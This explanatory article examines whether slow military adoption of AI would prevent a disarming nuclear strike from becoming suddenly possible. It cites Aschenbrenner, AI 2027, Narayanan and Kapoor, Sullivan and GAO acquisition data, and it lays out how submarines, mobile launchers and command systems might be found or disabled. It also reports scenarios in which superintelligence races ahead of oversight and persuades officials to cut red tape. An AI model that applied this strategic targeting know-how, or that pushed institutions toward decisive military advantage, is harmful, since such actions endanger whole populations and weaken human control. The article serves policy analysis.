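# Slow military adoption of AI as a reason a disarming nuclear strike could not become possible suddenly

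## What a disarming strike is and what forces it would need

A disarming strike, which strategists also call a splendid first strike, is an attack that destroys or disables so much of a rival's nuclear forces that the rival cannot retaliate effectively. No nuclear power has attempted one against another, partly because the attacker would have to find and hit almost every weapon at about the same time, and nuclear powers have spent decades making that hard. Since about 2024, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that very advanced AI could make a disarming strike possible, perhaps within months or a few years after such AI arrives.

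Such a strike would remove the basis of nuclear deterrence, the practice of dissuading an adversary from attacking by making the likely penalty outweigh any gain. Deterrence between nuclear powers rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. While both sides have it, striking first is suicidal. Second-strike capability also limits what a stronger state can demand in peacetime. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that although the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, Washington has little leverage on the matters Russian leaders care about most, because they can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear weapons do not deter all aggression, however. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib,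 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable.

### How nuclear forces survive an attack

Deterrence depends less on the size of an arsenal than on how much of it would survive an attack. The United States divides its weapons among missiles in underground silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers, so that no single method of attack can reach them all. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire nuclear missiles and can survive by moving and hiding. The United States has none because its leaders judged that the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highways.

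A submarine on patrol survives by staying hidden. The search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies have to listen for submarines instead. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it and is itself noisy. Builders also design propellers, hull coatings and machinery to be quiet, and nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they have occasionally collided. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a disarming strike that missed even one would probably fail. But the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean.

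Mobile launchers are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are. To hide them, crews park them under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and drive them in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. In most unclassified models of an attack on them, the attacker never gets an exact position and uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. Anything that narrows this area therefore helps the attacker, whereas faster trucks widen it.

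Silos are built to withstand attack rather than to avoid detection, and only a near-direct hit, preferably with a nuclear weapon, is sure to destroy the missile inside. Silo missiles are also the quickest to fire, which makes them well suited to launch on warning, the policy of retaliating as soon as sensors detect an incoming attack and before any warhead lands. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and the defender's leaders have to detect the attack, believe the warning and give the order within that time. An attacker can shorten that time by using submarine-launched missiles, which could cover 2,000 kilometers in only 10 minutes on a low, flat path, according to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026).

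### Three routes to a disarming capability

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, distinguish three ways to take away a rival's second strike. A state could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons. It could disable the rival's nuclear command and control, which is the people, warning sensors and communications through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. Or it could build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back. Any of these would require a disarming capability, meaning all the fielded sensors, weapons, defenses, software and trained people that a disarming strike needs. A system is fielded only once trained units have it and can use it in operations, so a design or a working prototype is not enough.

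Destroying all the weapons depends above all on sensors. To find submarines, Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites, which might pick up the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Other satellites would send laser pulses into the water and could, in clear weather, detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface. Both would give positions only now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine continuously. Software would combine the satellite data with sonar and readings from magnetic detectors, which respond to a steel hull. Winter-Levy doubts that this would track submarines reliably. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of today's drones have little endurance, and a rival could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

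The search for mobile launchers starts from a better position. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China displays its launchers at parades in Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. Winter-Levy describes the search as recognizing patterns in a large body of data, a proven kind of application for AI. A strike would still need weapons close enough to every submarine to sink it within minutes, and enough accurate missiles for the silos and the launcher areas. Some of that hardware is already in service. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found in 2017 that modern missiles are far more precise than those of the Cold War.

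An attack on command and control would rely more on software. The American system has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites that watch for launches, ground radars, and fixed and mobile command centers. An attacker would want anti-satellite weapons, a way to track and hit command posts on trucks and aircraft, and malicious code already planted in the rival's networks. But some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Goldstein and Salib also note that the weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be open to attack. Killing leaders or cutting off their communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union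 built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy therefore sees cyberattack mainly as a way to gain time to find and destroy the weapons.

Missile defense has to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish real warheads from decoys, and hit them, all in less than half an hour. Better software could help predict flight paths and identify decoys, but the defense would also need a great many physical interceptors already in place. Pimpale envisions tens of thousands in orbit, similar to Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan of the 1980s that its sponsors dropped because of the cost. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop other means of delivery, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, or a bomb that agents had smuggled in beforehand.

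Sorted by target and by kind, the forces come out as follows.

| Target | Hardware | Software | Trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Radar and laser satellites, undersea sensors, underwater drones, torpedoes or similar weapons | Combining data from many sensors, steering the drones | Sonar and satellite analysts, drone operators, naval crews |
| Mobile launchers | Surveillance satellites and aircraft, fast missiles, warheads | Recognizing launchers in images and signals, rapid retargeting | Intelligence analysts, strike planners, missile crews |
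| Silos and bomber bases | Fast, accurate missiles and warheads | Planning and timing the attack | Strike planners, missile and submarine crews |
| Nuclear command and control | Anti-satellite weapons, weapons against command posts and aircraft | Malicious code, tools for finding vulnerabilities, tracking of mobile posts | Cyber operators, strike planners |
| Missiles that survive the strike | Interceptors on the ground or in orbit, tracking radars and satellites | Predicting flight paths, telling warheads from decoys, assigning interceptors | Missile-defense crews and commanders |

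Most of the software in the third column is useless without sensors to supply its data or weapons to act on its output. The main exceptions are malicious code and programs that sift data a state already collects.

A state would not have to perfect every row. A strong missile defense could intercept surviving missiles, so the first strike could be less thorough, and a cyberattack that delayed the rival's orders would give the attacker more time to find and destroy its weapons. How many weapons the strike and defenses together must stop is a political judgment. Most academic theorists of deterrence hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would gain the United States little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate it. American policy has long leaned toward what strategists call damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing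 twenty. A government that favored damage limitation might consider a much smaller set of forces enough.

### The claim of a rapid decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that AI could quickly make a disarming strike possible in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at every intellectual task, to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argues that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and thinks it likely that the advantage could "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent." Better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear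 forces from inside the adversary's country, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

Aschenbrenner supports this with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The coalition's units already had that equipment when the fighting began, so the war is good evidence of how much a technological lead helps once units have the new equipment, but not of how long it takes to equip them. He concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down.

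Situational Awareness also contains a faster version of the claim, in which a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. In this version, the first superintelligences would win before anyone had deployed them widely, for instance by shutting down the rival's military through hacking or threatening its leaders with smaller drone swarms. The slower version needs an industrial boom to produce the hardware listed in the table, while the faster one is meant to work without most of it.

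*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in April 2025, puts dates to a similar course of events. In August 2027, officials wonder whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenseless. Superintelligence arrives that December. By the middle of 2028, an AI system is promising the American military new weapons within a few months. The scenario's list of possible weapons includes a few thousand underwater drones that would tail enemy submarines, ready to attack together. New interceptors are in place in 2029, but China has been building too, there are new missiles that are harder to intercept, and neither side disarms the other. Even in this scenario, with red tape waived and an AI directing the factories, at least a year passes between superintelligence and the new arsenals. In the alternative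 ending, the design of new robots runs at superhuman speed, but buying, assembling and transporting equipment holds everything up. The dates are also earlier than the authors themselves expected, since their median forecasts for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

Winter-Levy named Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as another writer who thinks AI could bring complete dominance. Fear of such a lead also motivates the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it could succeed. Pimpale argues for a slower and more conventional route, in which AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. Some projects that are physically possible but now too expensive would then become affordable.

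Much of the criticism of these claims concerns whether AI could ever disarm a nuclear power. Goldstein and Salib are unsure that it could, since the weapons are simple, their locations are closely guarded, and physics limits how much usable sound travels through seawater. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Edward Geist of RAND has argued that parts of the problem may be impossible for any computer to solve, however advanced.

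Even if all these critics are wrong, a disarming capability might not arrive suddenly. Suppose the sensors and interceptors would work, but take fifteen years to build in plain view. The rival could spend those years adding submarines, decoys and launchers. The attacker's fielding time runs from the AI breakthrough to a fielded disarming capability that rests on it. The rival's warning time is how long it takes to notice the threat, and its response time is how long it then needs to make its forces survivable again. If the fielding time is shorter than the other two combined, a window of vulnerability opens, during which the attacker can disarm the rival before it restores its second strike. One reply to Aschenbrenner and the rest is that militaries adopt new technology too slowly for a state with a large lead in AI to open such a window.

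## The argument from slow adoption and its premises

The reply to Aschenbrenner, often made in passing, is that armed forces are slow, so a breakthrough in AI would leave everyone time to adjust. This reply relies on an argument about adoption, the process by which a military takes a technology into regular use and changes its organization to suit it. The argument has five premises.

1. To disarm a rival, a state must field a disarming capability. Inventing the technology behind it is not enough.
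2. Fielding involves much more than research. The military has to buy and build the equipment, test it, join the parts into a working whole, and write and teach new doctrine, meaning the rules for how its forces fight.
3. This work takes years, even if the AI breakthrough happens overnight.
4. The rival notices while the work is going on and begins to protect its nuclear forces.
5. The rival finishes before the attacker does.

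If all five premises hold, a disarming strike cannot become possible suddenly. Writers seldom state the last one, but the conclusion depends on it, because an attacker that needs ten years to adopt AI can still win against a rival that needs twelve.

Even people who think AI could make a disarming strike possible mostly accept that a state would have to field the forces for it. The main exception is Aschenbrenner's faster scenario, which needs little new hardware. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a nation that uses AI to "design, field, and deploy at scale" the sensors and missiles it needs. He disagrees with the slow-adoption camp about how long fielding them would take and what it would cost. The dispute is mostly about time, and the fullest case for slow adoption comes from writers who were thinking about offices, factories and hospitals.

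### The "AI as normal technology" view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make that case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" to mean that it will probably change the economy as electricity and the internet did, over decades, with people and institutions controlling much of the pace.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to economic effect into stages and argues that something limits the speed of each. Invention is the development of new AI methods. Innovation turns those methods into products that people can use. Diffusion is the spread of those products through organizations and society. In slides of the same title, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and a later stage of adaptation. The first three columns below follow his slides, and the last adds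 a rough military counterpart.

| Stage | Civilian example | What limits the speed | Military counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | A method for finding submarine wakes in radar data |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | The last details are hard, and a product that can do a task may not do it reliably | A working satellite or interceptor |
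| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety | The first trained units |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Changes to organizations, laws and norms | New doctrine and command arrangements across the force |

This civilian scheme leaves out mass production. Software hardly needs it, because a company can release a new product to millions of people in a day. But a state that wanted thousands of interceptors would have to manufacture and launch each one, so the scheme probably omits a large part of the delay for hardware.

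Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on history. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who just switched to electricity gained little. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They learned how to do this by experiment.

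Their other main example compares AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which supplies better data for the next version. That loop took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn from their crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever a task is hard to simulate and errors have serious consequences. They add that much of what an organization knows is not written down, so each organization may have to go through the loop for itself. Hunting submarines seems to fit this description well, because the sea is hard to simulate, the target is trying to hide, and experienced sonar crews surely know things that aren't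 in any manual.

Faster AI research would not change their conclusion much. They write that the argument applies even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up," because it concerns what happens after invention. They explained the reason more exactly in a guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many of the limits are in laws, institutions and habits outside the AI system, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones.

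The history is weaker evidence about a disarming strike than it seems. Electrification took 40 years to raise productivity across an entire economy, in which a great many owners decided separately whether to rebuild. That figure does not show how quickly one rich and determined owner could have done it. A disarming capability needs only one military to adopt the technology, and perhaps only a few of its branches, so the figure of "decades" does not carry over. The reasons for the delay may still apply, because a military also has to reorganize around new equipment and learn by trial where mistakes have serious consequences.

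### From civilian AI to nuclear forces

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay explicitly excludes military AI because it involves "classified capabilities and unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis." Anyone who cites the essay as evidence that militaries will be slow to adopt AI is therefore extending its argument to a case they excluded. Readers who stop after the first part, on the speed of diffusion, could miss the exclusion, which comes in a later part on arms races. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat it a few pages later, where they argue that nuclear power is a better comparison for civilian AI than nuclear weapons are.

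Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani come closest to making this argument. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy considered a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, and assumed for the sake of argument that most of the technical obstacles to a disarming strike had vanished. He still expected institutions to lag, because states rarely absorb advanced technology as fast as it appears. He said they have to test it, rewrite doctrine and change their bureaucracies. He thought nuclear forces would take especially long, because the attacker would have to rehearse thousands of steps with no room for error, without alarming the rival into striking first.

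The pair also supply the premise about the rival, arguing that any nuclear power would respond during the years its opponent took to develop missile defenses. The rival would not need equally good AI, because many ways to protect launchers are simple and cheap.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani offer informed judgment rather than measured delays, and neither treats slow institutions as a guarantee against a sudden disarming capability. Winter-Levy called the length of the adoption lag unknowable and expected it to vary greatly between states and leaders. Lalwani said a fast takeoff could change the calculation and that governments should prepare for one even if they think it unlikely.

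For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often took a similar view and named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and not on the technology. He compared the problem to setting a feast before someone whose jaw is wired shut. He was speaking of the military in general, not of any particular weapon. Political scientists, including Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding, have tried to explain why some states assimilate new technology sooner than others.

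The same paper gives an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing go ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles at sea. Before the last of them makes its first deployment, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what anyone expected it to be at the end of that submarine's service life. The attacker would still have to use that science to build and field sensors. But the defender is a military too, and it cannot quickly replace a fleet it designed with slower scientific progress in mind. If armed forces are slow to adopt technology, the defender's are probably slow as well, which makes the defender less safe.

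### Sullivan's objection: military incentives

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, denies that the civilian pattern applies to armed forces. He begins with February 2026, when the Pentagon labeled the AI company Anthropic a national security risk because it had restricted how the military could use its models. Less than a day later, the military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude as it began operations in Iran. Sullivan takes this as a sign of how deeply the technology was already embedded. He argues that three things that slow civilian adoption are weak or even reversed in the military.

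First, militaries have a stronger incentive than hospitals to adopt new tools. A hospital that is running well has little to gain from an untested tool and may be sued if the tool fails, while a commander who passes up a new tool may lose to an enemy who adopted it. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy makes rapid adoption official policy, on the principle that "speed wins." It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and it calls for a review of the resources given to exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

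Sullivan's second point is that other people bear the consequences of the military's mistakes. Taxpayers cover failed projects, which is partly why the Pentagon could sign contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025 instead of choosing one. Mistakes can also kill civilians on the battlefield. With AI tools, Israeli forces went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, and each new target may lead to more bystander deaths. Ukrainians bear the consequences if a weapon fails in Test in Ukraine, a government-backed program that lets foreign firms try out weapons at the front. The head of the accelerator that runs the program advertises that nobody has to wait months for a testing permit.

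Third, secrecy prevents the scandals and lawsuits that slow civilian adoption, such as those that follow when a judge notices a legal citation invented by a chatbot. If a classified system picks the wrong target, outsiders may never learn of it.

Sullivan makes a good case that militaries can adopt software quickly, and his evidence is recent. But his examples are software on computers that militaries already had, target lists for aircraft already flying, and weapons small enough to try at the front. None involves a constellation of satellites or large numbers of drones spread across an ocean. He also notes that many expensive weapons projects never reached the battlefield. He takes this to show that militaries can tolerate failure, but it equally shows that eagerness and money often do not produce a fielded system.

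His point about costs works differently for a disarming strike. If the strike misses a single submarine, retaliation may destroy the attacker's cities and perhaps kill the leaders who ordered the strike. No government can shift that harm onto foreigners or future taxpayers. Fear of retaliation should make leaders demand far more proof than they would for a target list in Gaza. That fear would restrain them much less while they were only building the forces, since a government can buy satellites and interceptors without having decided to attack anyone.

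Secrecy may be the part of the objection that most weakens the argument, though Sullivan is concerned with courts and the public, not foreign intelligence services. Classification that hides a program from judges can also hide it from the rival. The rival would then notice later, and even a slow military might finish before the rival could respond.

### The AI Futures Project's objection: the fastest adopters

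A few months after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper argues that they looked only at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples was a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did badly once hospitals began to use it. Buying such a tool takes meetings, a contract, technical staff and training sessions. Meanwhile, the paper replies, doctors simply started asking ChatGPT. In a study it cites, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions being involved.

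In their scenario, only three kinds of adopter matter much: the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies can use their own models the day they finish them, which in this account is enough to produce superintelligence. Superintelligence can then help clear the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The authors also think Narayanan and Kapoor cannot dismiss the danger of an arms race while leaving out the military, which is central to it.

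They also reject the lesson of the self-driving car, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months. In their view, the two decades that AI needed show only how much data it required at the time, and later systems may learn from far less. This is a fair point about learning, and it could matter for submarine detection, where examples are rare. But a military would still want to know how often the trained system was wrong, and finding out requires trials with real submarines.

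Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, but they address speed in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that "deployment is not diffusion," meaning that people with access to a capability may not use it, or may not use it for anything important. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. These figures are now old, and they describe individuals who were free to ignore the technology, unlike soldiers whose commanders order them to use it.

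Among states, the fastest adopter determines when a disarming capability first appears. If eight nuclear powers are cautious and the ninth is reckless, the ninth determines when the danger begins, whatever the average pace across all nine. Within a single state's forces, however, the slowest necessary part sets the pace. Suppose that target-recognition software takes six months to field, satellites take four years, and interceptors take six years, with two more years to train their crews. The whole capability then takes eight years, even if AI cuts the time for the software to a week.

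A government that favored damage limitation, however, might do without the interceptors, and in this example it would be ready in four years. The fielding time is therefore the time needed to field the slowest part of the quickest set of forces that its leaders consider sufficient. AI Futures concedes that industrial uses of AI face more barriers, especially where someone has to build robots and refit factories, but does not consider those barriers insurmountable.

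The two camps later wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which they still have their main disagreement, over how fast AI will progress. *AI 2027* forecasts continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year.

Narayanan and Kapoor have recently put more emphasis on changing the bottlenecks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capabilities will. But they criticize people who name a bottleneck and stop there. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, and skeptics correctly respond that clinical trials take years. The next question is whether trials could go faster, perhaps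 by using computer simulation for some of the testing.

They write about civilian institutions, and they want the bottlenecks to shrink so that people get the benefits. The same reasoning applies to militaries, where faster adoption would be much less welcome. If someone estimates that a military needs five years to integrate a new system, fear of a rival, a larger budget or better AI might bring that down to two. Some of those years are probably lost to habit and paperwork, and others go into manufacturing and trials. A rival cannot tell from the total alone which years it can count on.

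### When a window of vulnerability opens

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the central comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage, in calendar months or years, and how fast the threatened states adapt. Dangerous windows open when the advantage develops faster than those states adapt, either because AI is moving very quickly or because the rival's government is slow to act.

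In terms of the three times defined earlier, let *F* be the attacker's fielding time, *W* the rival's warning time and *R* its response time, all in years. The attacker is ready after *F* years and the rival is safe again after *W* + *R*, so a window of vulnerability opens if

*F* < *W* + *R*,

and it lasts for the difference, *W* + *R* − *F*.

If the attacker needs eight years to field its forces, and the rival needs two years to notice and four to respond, the rival is safe again in year six. That is two years before the attacker is ready, so the attacker has no window for a disarming strike. If AI cuts the fielding time to three years and the rival is no faster, the attacker is ready in year three, one year into the rival's response, and has a window until year six. The table adds three more cases. All the numbers are invented to show how the condition works.

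| Case | Fielding | Warning | Response | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attacker | 8 years | 2 years | 4 years | None |
| Fast attacker | 3 years | 2 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Slow attacker, hidden program | 8 years | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Fast attacker, alert rival | 3 years | 1 year | 2 years | None |
| Hidden advance in software | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |

The argument from slow adoption tends to leave out the hidden program. In that case the attacker is as slow as in the first row, but a window still opens because the rival learns of the program too late. In the alert rival case, fast fielding does no harm if the rival notices and responds just as quickly. An extra year of warning therefore helps the rival as much as a year of delay in the attacker's factories.

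The last row is the most worrying. It follows Winter-Levy's distinction between advances a rival can see, such as interceptors going into orbit or sensors spreading across the ocean, and advances it may not see, such as a sudden large improvement in how well computers analyze images and signals that the attacker already collects. In the table's example, the attacker is ready after one year and the rival finds out after three, so the rival does not know it is in danger for the first two years of the window. Better analysis would be enough for a strike only if the attacker already had everything else it needed.

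The Cold War offers a partial precedent for a slow response. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, whose work Winter-Levy cited, attribute the US Navy's success against Soviet submarines partly to the Soviet Union's slowness to adapt. Even so, the American advantage never came near to allowing a disarming strike. The formula also omits an advantage that defenders have. To keep its deterrent, a state need only leave the attacker in serious doubt about whether a strike would succeed, and it can often do that with decoys and netting long before it could design a new submarine.

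The condition simplifies in two other ways. First, it treats the fielding time, *F*, as fixed, but a rival that responds by adding launchers gives the attacker more targets to cover and so lengthens *F*. Second, it assumes that the attacker knows when its window opens and closes. A government that believed it had a three-year window, but was unsure when it had opened or would close, might never act on it, so war is probably less likely than the table suggests. This uncertainty does not help the rival much in a crisis, when the attacker may only have to appear ready.

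Whether slow adoption protects a rival therefore depends on the rival's speed as much as on the attacker's. If the rival needs two years to notice and four more to recover, it is protected when fielding takes seven years but not when it takes five, though most people would call both slow.

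## Buying and building the sensors, weapons and defenses

The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapons programs each year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the 43 major programs that had reached initial operational capability took about 11 years on average to get there. A system reaches this point once some units have received it in a basic but useful form and can operate and maintain it. Another 17 programs that had not yet reached it expected to need more than 12 years.

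These averages could be too short or too long as estimates of the time needed to field a disarming capability. They start at a program's formal start, so they may miss years of earlier study, and they end with the first units, although a disarming strike would need most of the force. They also omit 15 programs whose dates are missing or secret, including some so late that officials are still working out a new schedule. On the other hand, GAO looks at the most expensive weapons, such as aircraft carriers, which tend to take a long time to develop. Its figures also exclude classified programs, and a government preparing a disarming strike would probably classify much of the work.

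### From a stated need to a first delivery

A program starts with a statement of what the military needs. Officials then usually compare several possible solutions and settle the requirements in detail before design begins. The Navy has made this comparison for SSN(X), its next attack submarine, and is now writing the requirements, many years before construction. GAO points out that requirements fixed this early may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives.

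The program then needs money, and Congress may not provide it when the engineers are ready. The Navy delayed its planned first purchase of SSN(X) from 2035 to 2040 because of budget limits. Congress also often passes short-term budgets, which discourage companies from investing for the long term, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer. Lawmakers also protect old weapons. For over a decade they have kept the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone and spending the money on one that can better withstand jamming.

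In a June 2026 report on waste, GAO found that the Pentagon has an incentive to sign very large development contracts and spend a program's money quickly, because otherwise another program may get it. Awarding a contract takes time too, and companies can challenge the result in court. The Space Development Agency (SDA), which buys satellites for the Space Force, cut a planned batch of communications satellites from 210 to 190 partly because of one such challenge.

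Many programs sign contracts before their technology works, and this causes problems during design. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion developing a new control system for GPS satellites before its head of acquisition recommended canceling it. Under the traditional method, engineers develop hardware and software separately and pass through a fixed sequence of milestones, so a fault at one stage delays every later stage.

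Production can be slow even when the design is old. Shipyards have been building Virginia-class attack submarines for more than two decades, yet they finish about one a year, half the Navy's goal. The Navy received two boats of an earlier version in 2025, both more than three years late. Suppliers deliver parts late, and the yards cannot find enough experienced workers.

Engineering takes up only part of the time in this sequence. Better engineers could design a submarine faster and might avoid some later faults, but they could not make Congress fund it five years earlier.

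### A slow submarine and a fast satellite network

The Columbia class, the Navy's new missile submarine, is near the slow end of the range. The program began around 2011, and the Navy plans to have the first of twelve boats operational in October 2030. By July 2025 that boat was at least 18 months behind its contract schedule, with delivery expected in March 2029. The builders hope to recover more than a year by bringing its main sections to one yard in Groton, Connecticut, and finishing them there. Workers may then have to do tasks out of order, inside a hull that grows more cramped as equipment is installed. GAO reports that the Navy will not estimate an earlier delivery date until the builders show consistent improvement, which they have not yet done.

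The Columbia-class submarines are supposed to carry American nuclear missiles until 2084, and the submarines they replace start retiring in 2027. This gives the Navy a strong reason to hurry, but the shipyards are still slow.

Satellites can be much quicker to deploy. On December 5, 2026, SpaceX launched another load of small satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US spy satellite agency. It was the 16th launch for a network that now has hundreds of satellites, according to Greenwood (2026), in *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat*. The first launch was in May 2024. Much of the earlier development was secret, so the launch dates do not show how long the whole project took.

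SDA's record is better documented. According to GAO, it plans a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites, costing nearly $35 billion through fiscal 2029, and must replace each satellite about every five years. It buys them in batches so that each batch can carry newer technology. In December 2025 it signed agreements for its third batch of missile-tracking satellites, which it aims to start launching between April and June 2029, about three and a half years later.

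A satellite in orbit may still not be in service. When SDA launched its first 21 operational communications satellites in September 2025, it said they could start serving military commands within four to six months (Albon 2025, *Space Development Agency launches first operational satellites*). The expected date is now early 2027. By then, the satellites will have used up about a quarter of their five-year design life.

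A separate GAO report (2026) gives some reasons for the delays in SDA's missile-tracking satellites. The Pentagon overestimated how ready some critical parts were, including the spacecraft themselves, which added unplanned work. It also relied on each contractor's schedule and had no schedule for the whole system. An SDA spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that the agency disagreed with many of the specifics.

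Even with these delays, a new batch of satellites seems to take four or five years from contract to service, while the first Columbia-class submarine will have taken nearly twenty. Both are far from the 11-year average. A disarming capability that relies on satellites and existing missiles could therefore be ready long before one that needs new ships.

### Schedules for the hardware of a disarming strike

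Several current programs would supply parts of a force that could disarm a nuclear power. The Pentagon justifies them on other grounds, and nobody in Washington has announced a program for that purpose. The table gives the dates and delays that GAO reported in July 2026.

| Program | Possible use in a disarming strike | Schedule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDA missile-tracking satellites, first batch | Tracking missiles that the rival fires back | First launch no earlier than May 2026 | 13 months |
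| Missile-tracking satellites in higher orbits, first batch | Tracking missiles that the rival fires back | First launch in May 2027 | 8 months, all within the past year |
| Explorer-class surveillance ships | Listening for submarines with towed sonar | First ship in July 2031 | 4 years since the previous budget |
| Orca underwater drone | Carrying mines, and perhaps other equipment later | Last of five prototypes by January 2027 | About 5 years |
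| Virginia-class attack submarines, current version | Following and sinking missile submarines | About one boat a year | Nearly 3 years on average for the first ten |

The satellites are months late, but the ships and the underwater drone are years late. The longer delays are a problem for an attacker, because submarines are the hardest part of a rival's forces to destroy.

Mobile launchers are more exposed to satellites. Radar can pick out vehicles moving against a still background, a technique called ground moving target indication (GMTI). Everstine's *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027* reported that the Space Force and the NRO expected to field it from space as early as 2027, sooner than previously estimated. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in August that dedicated satellites would start launching as soon as 2028, although others already in orbit could support the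 work. The Space Force has since set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*.

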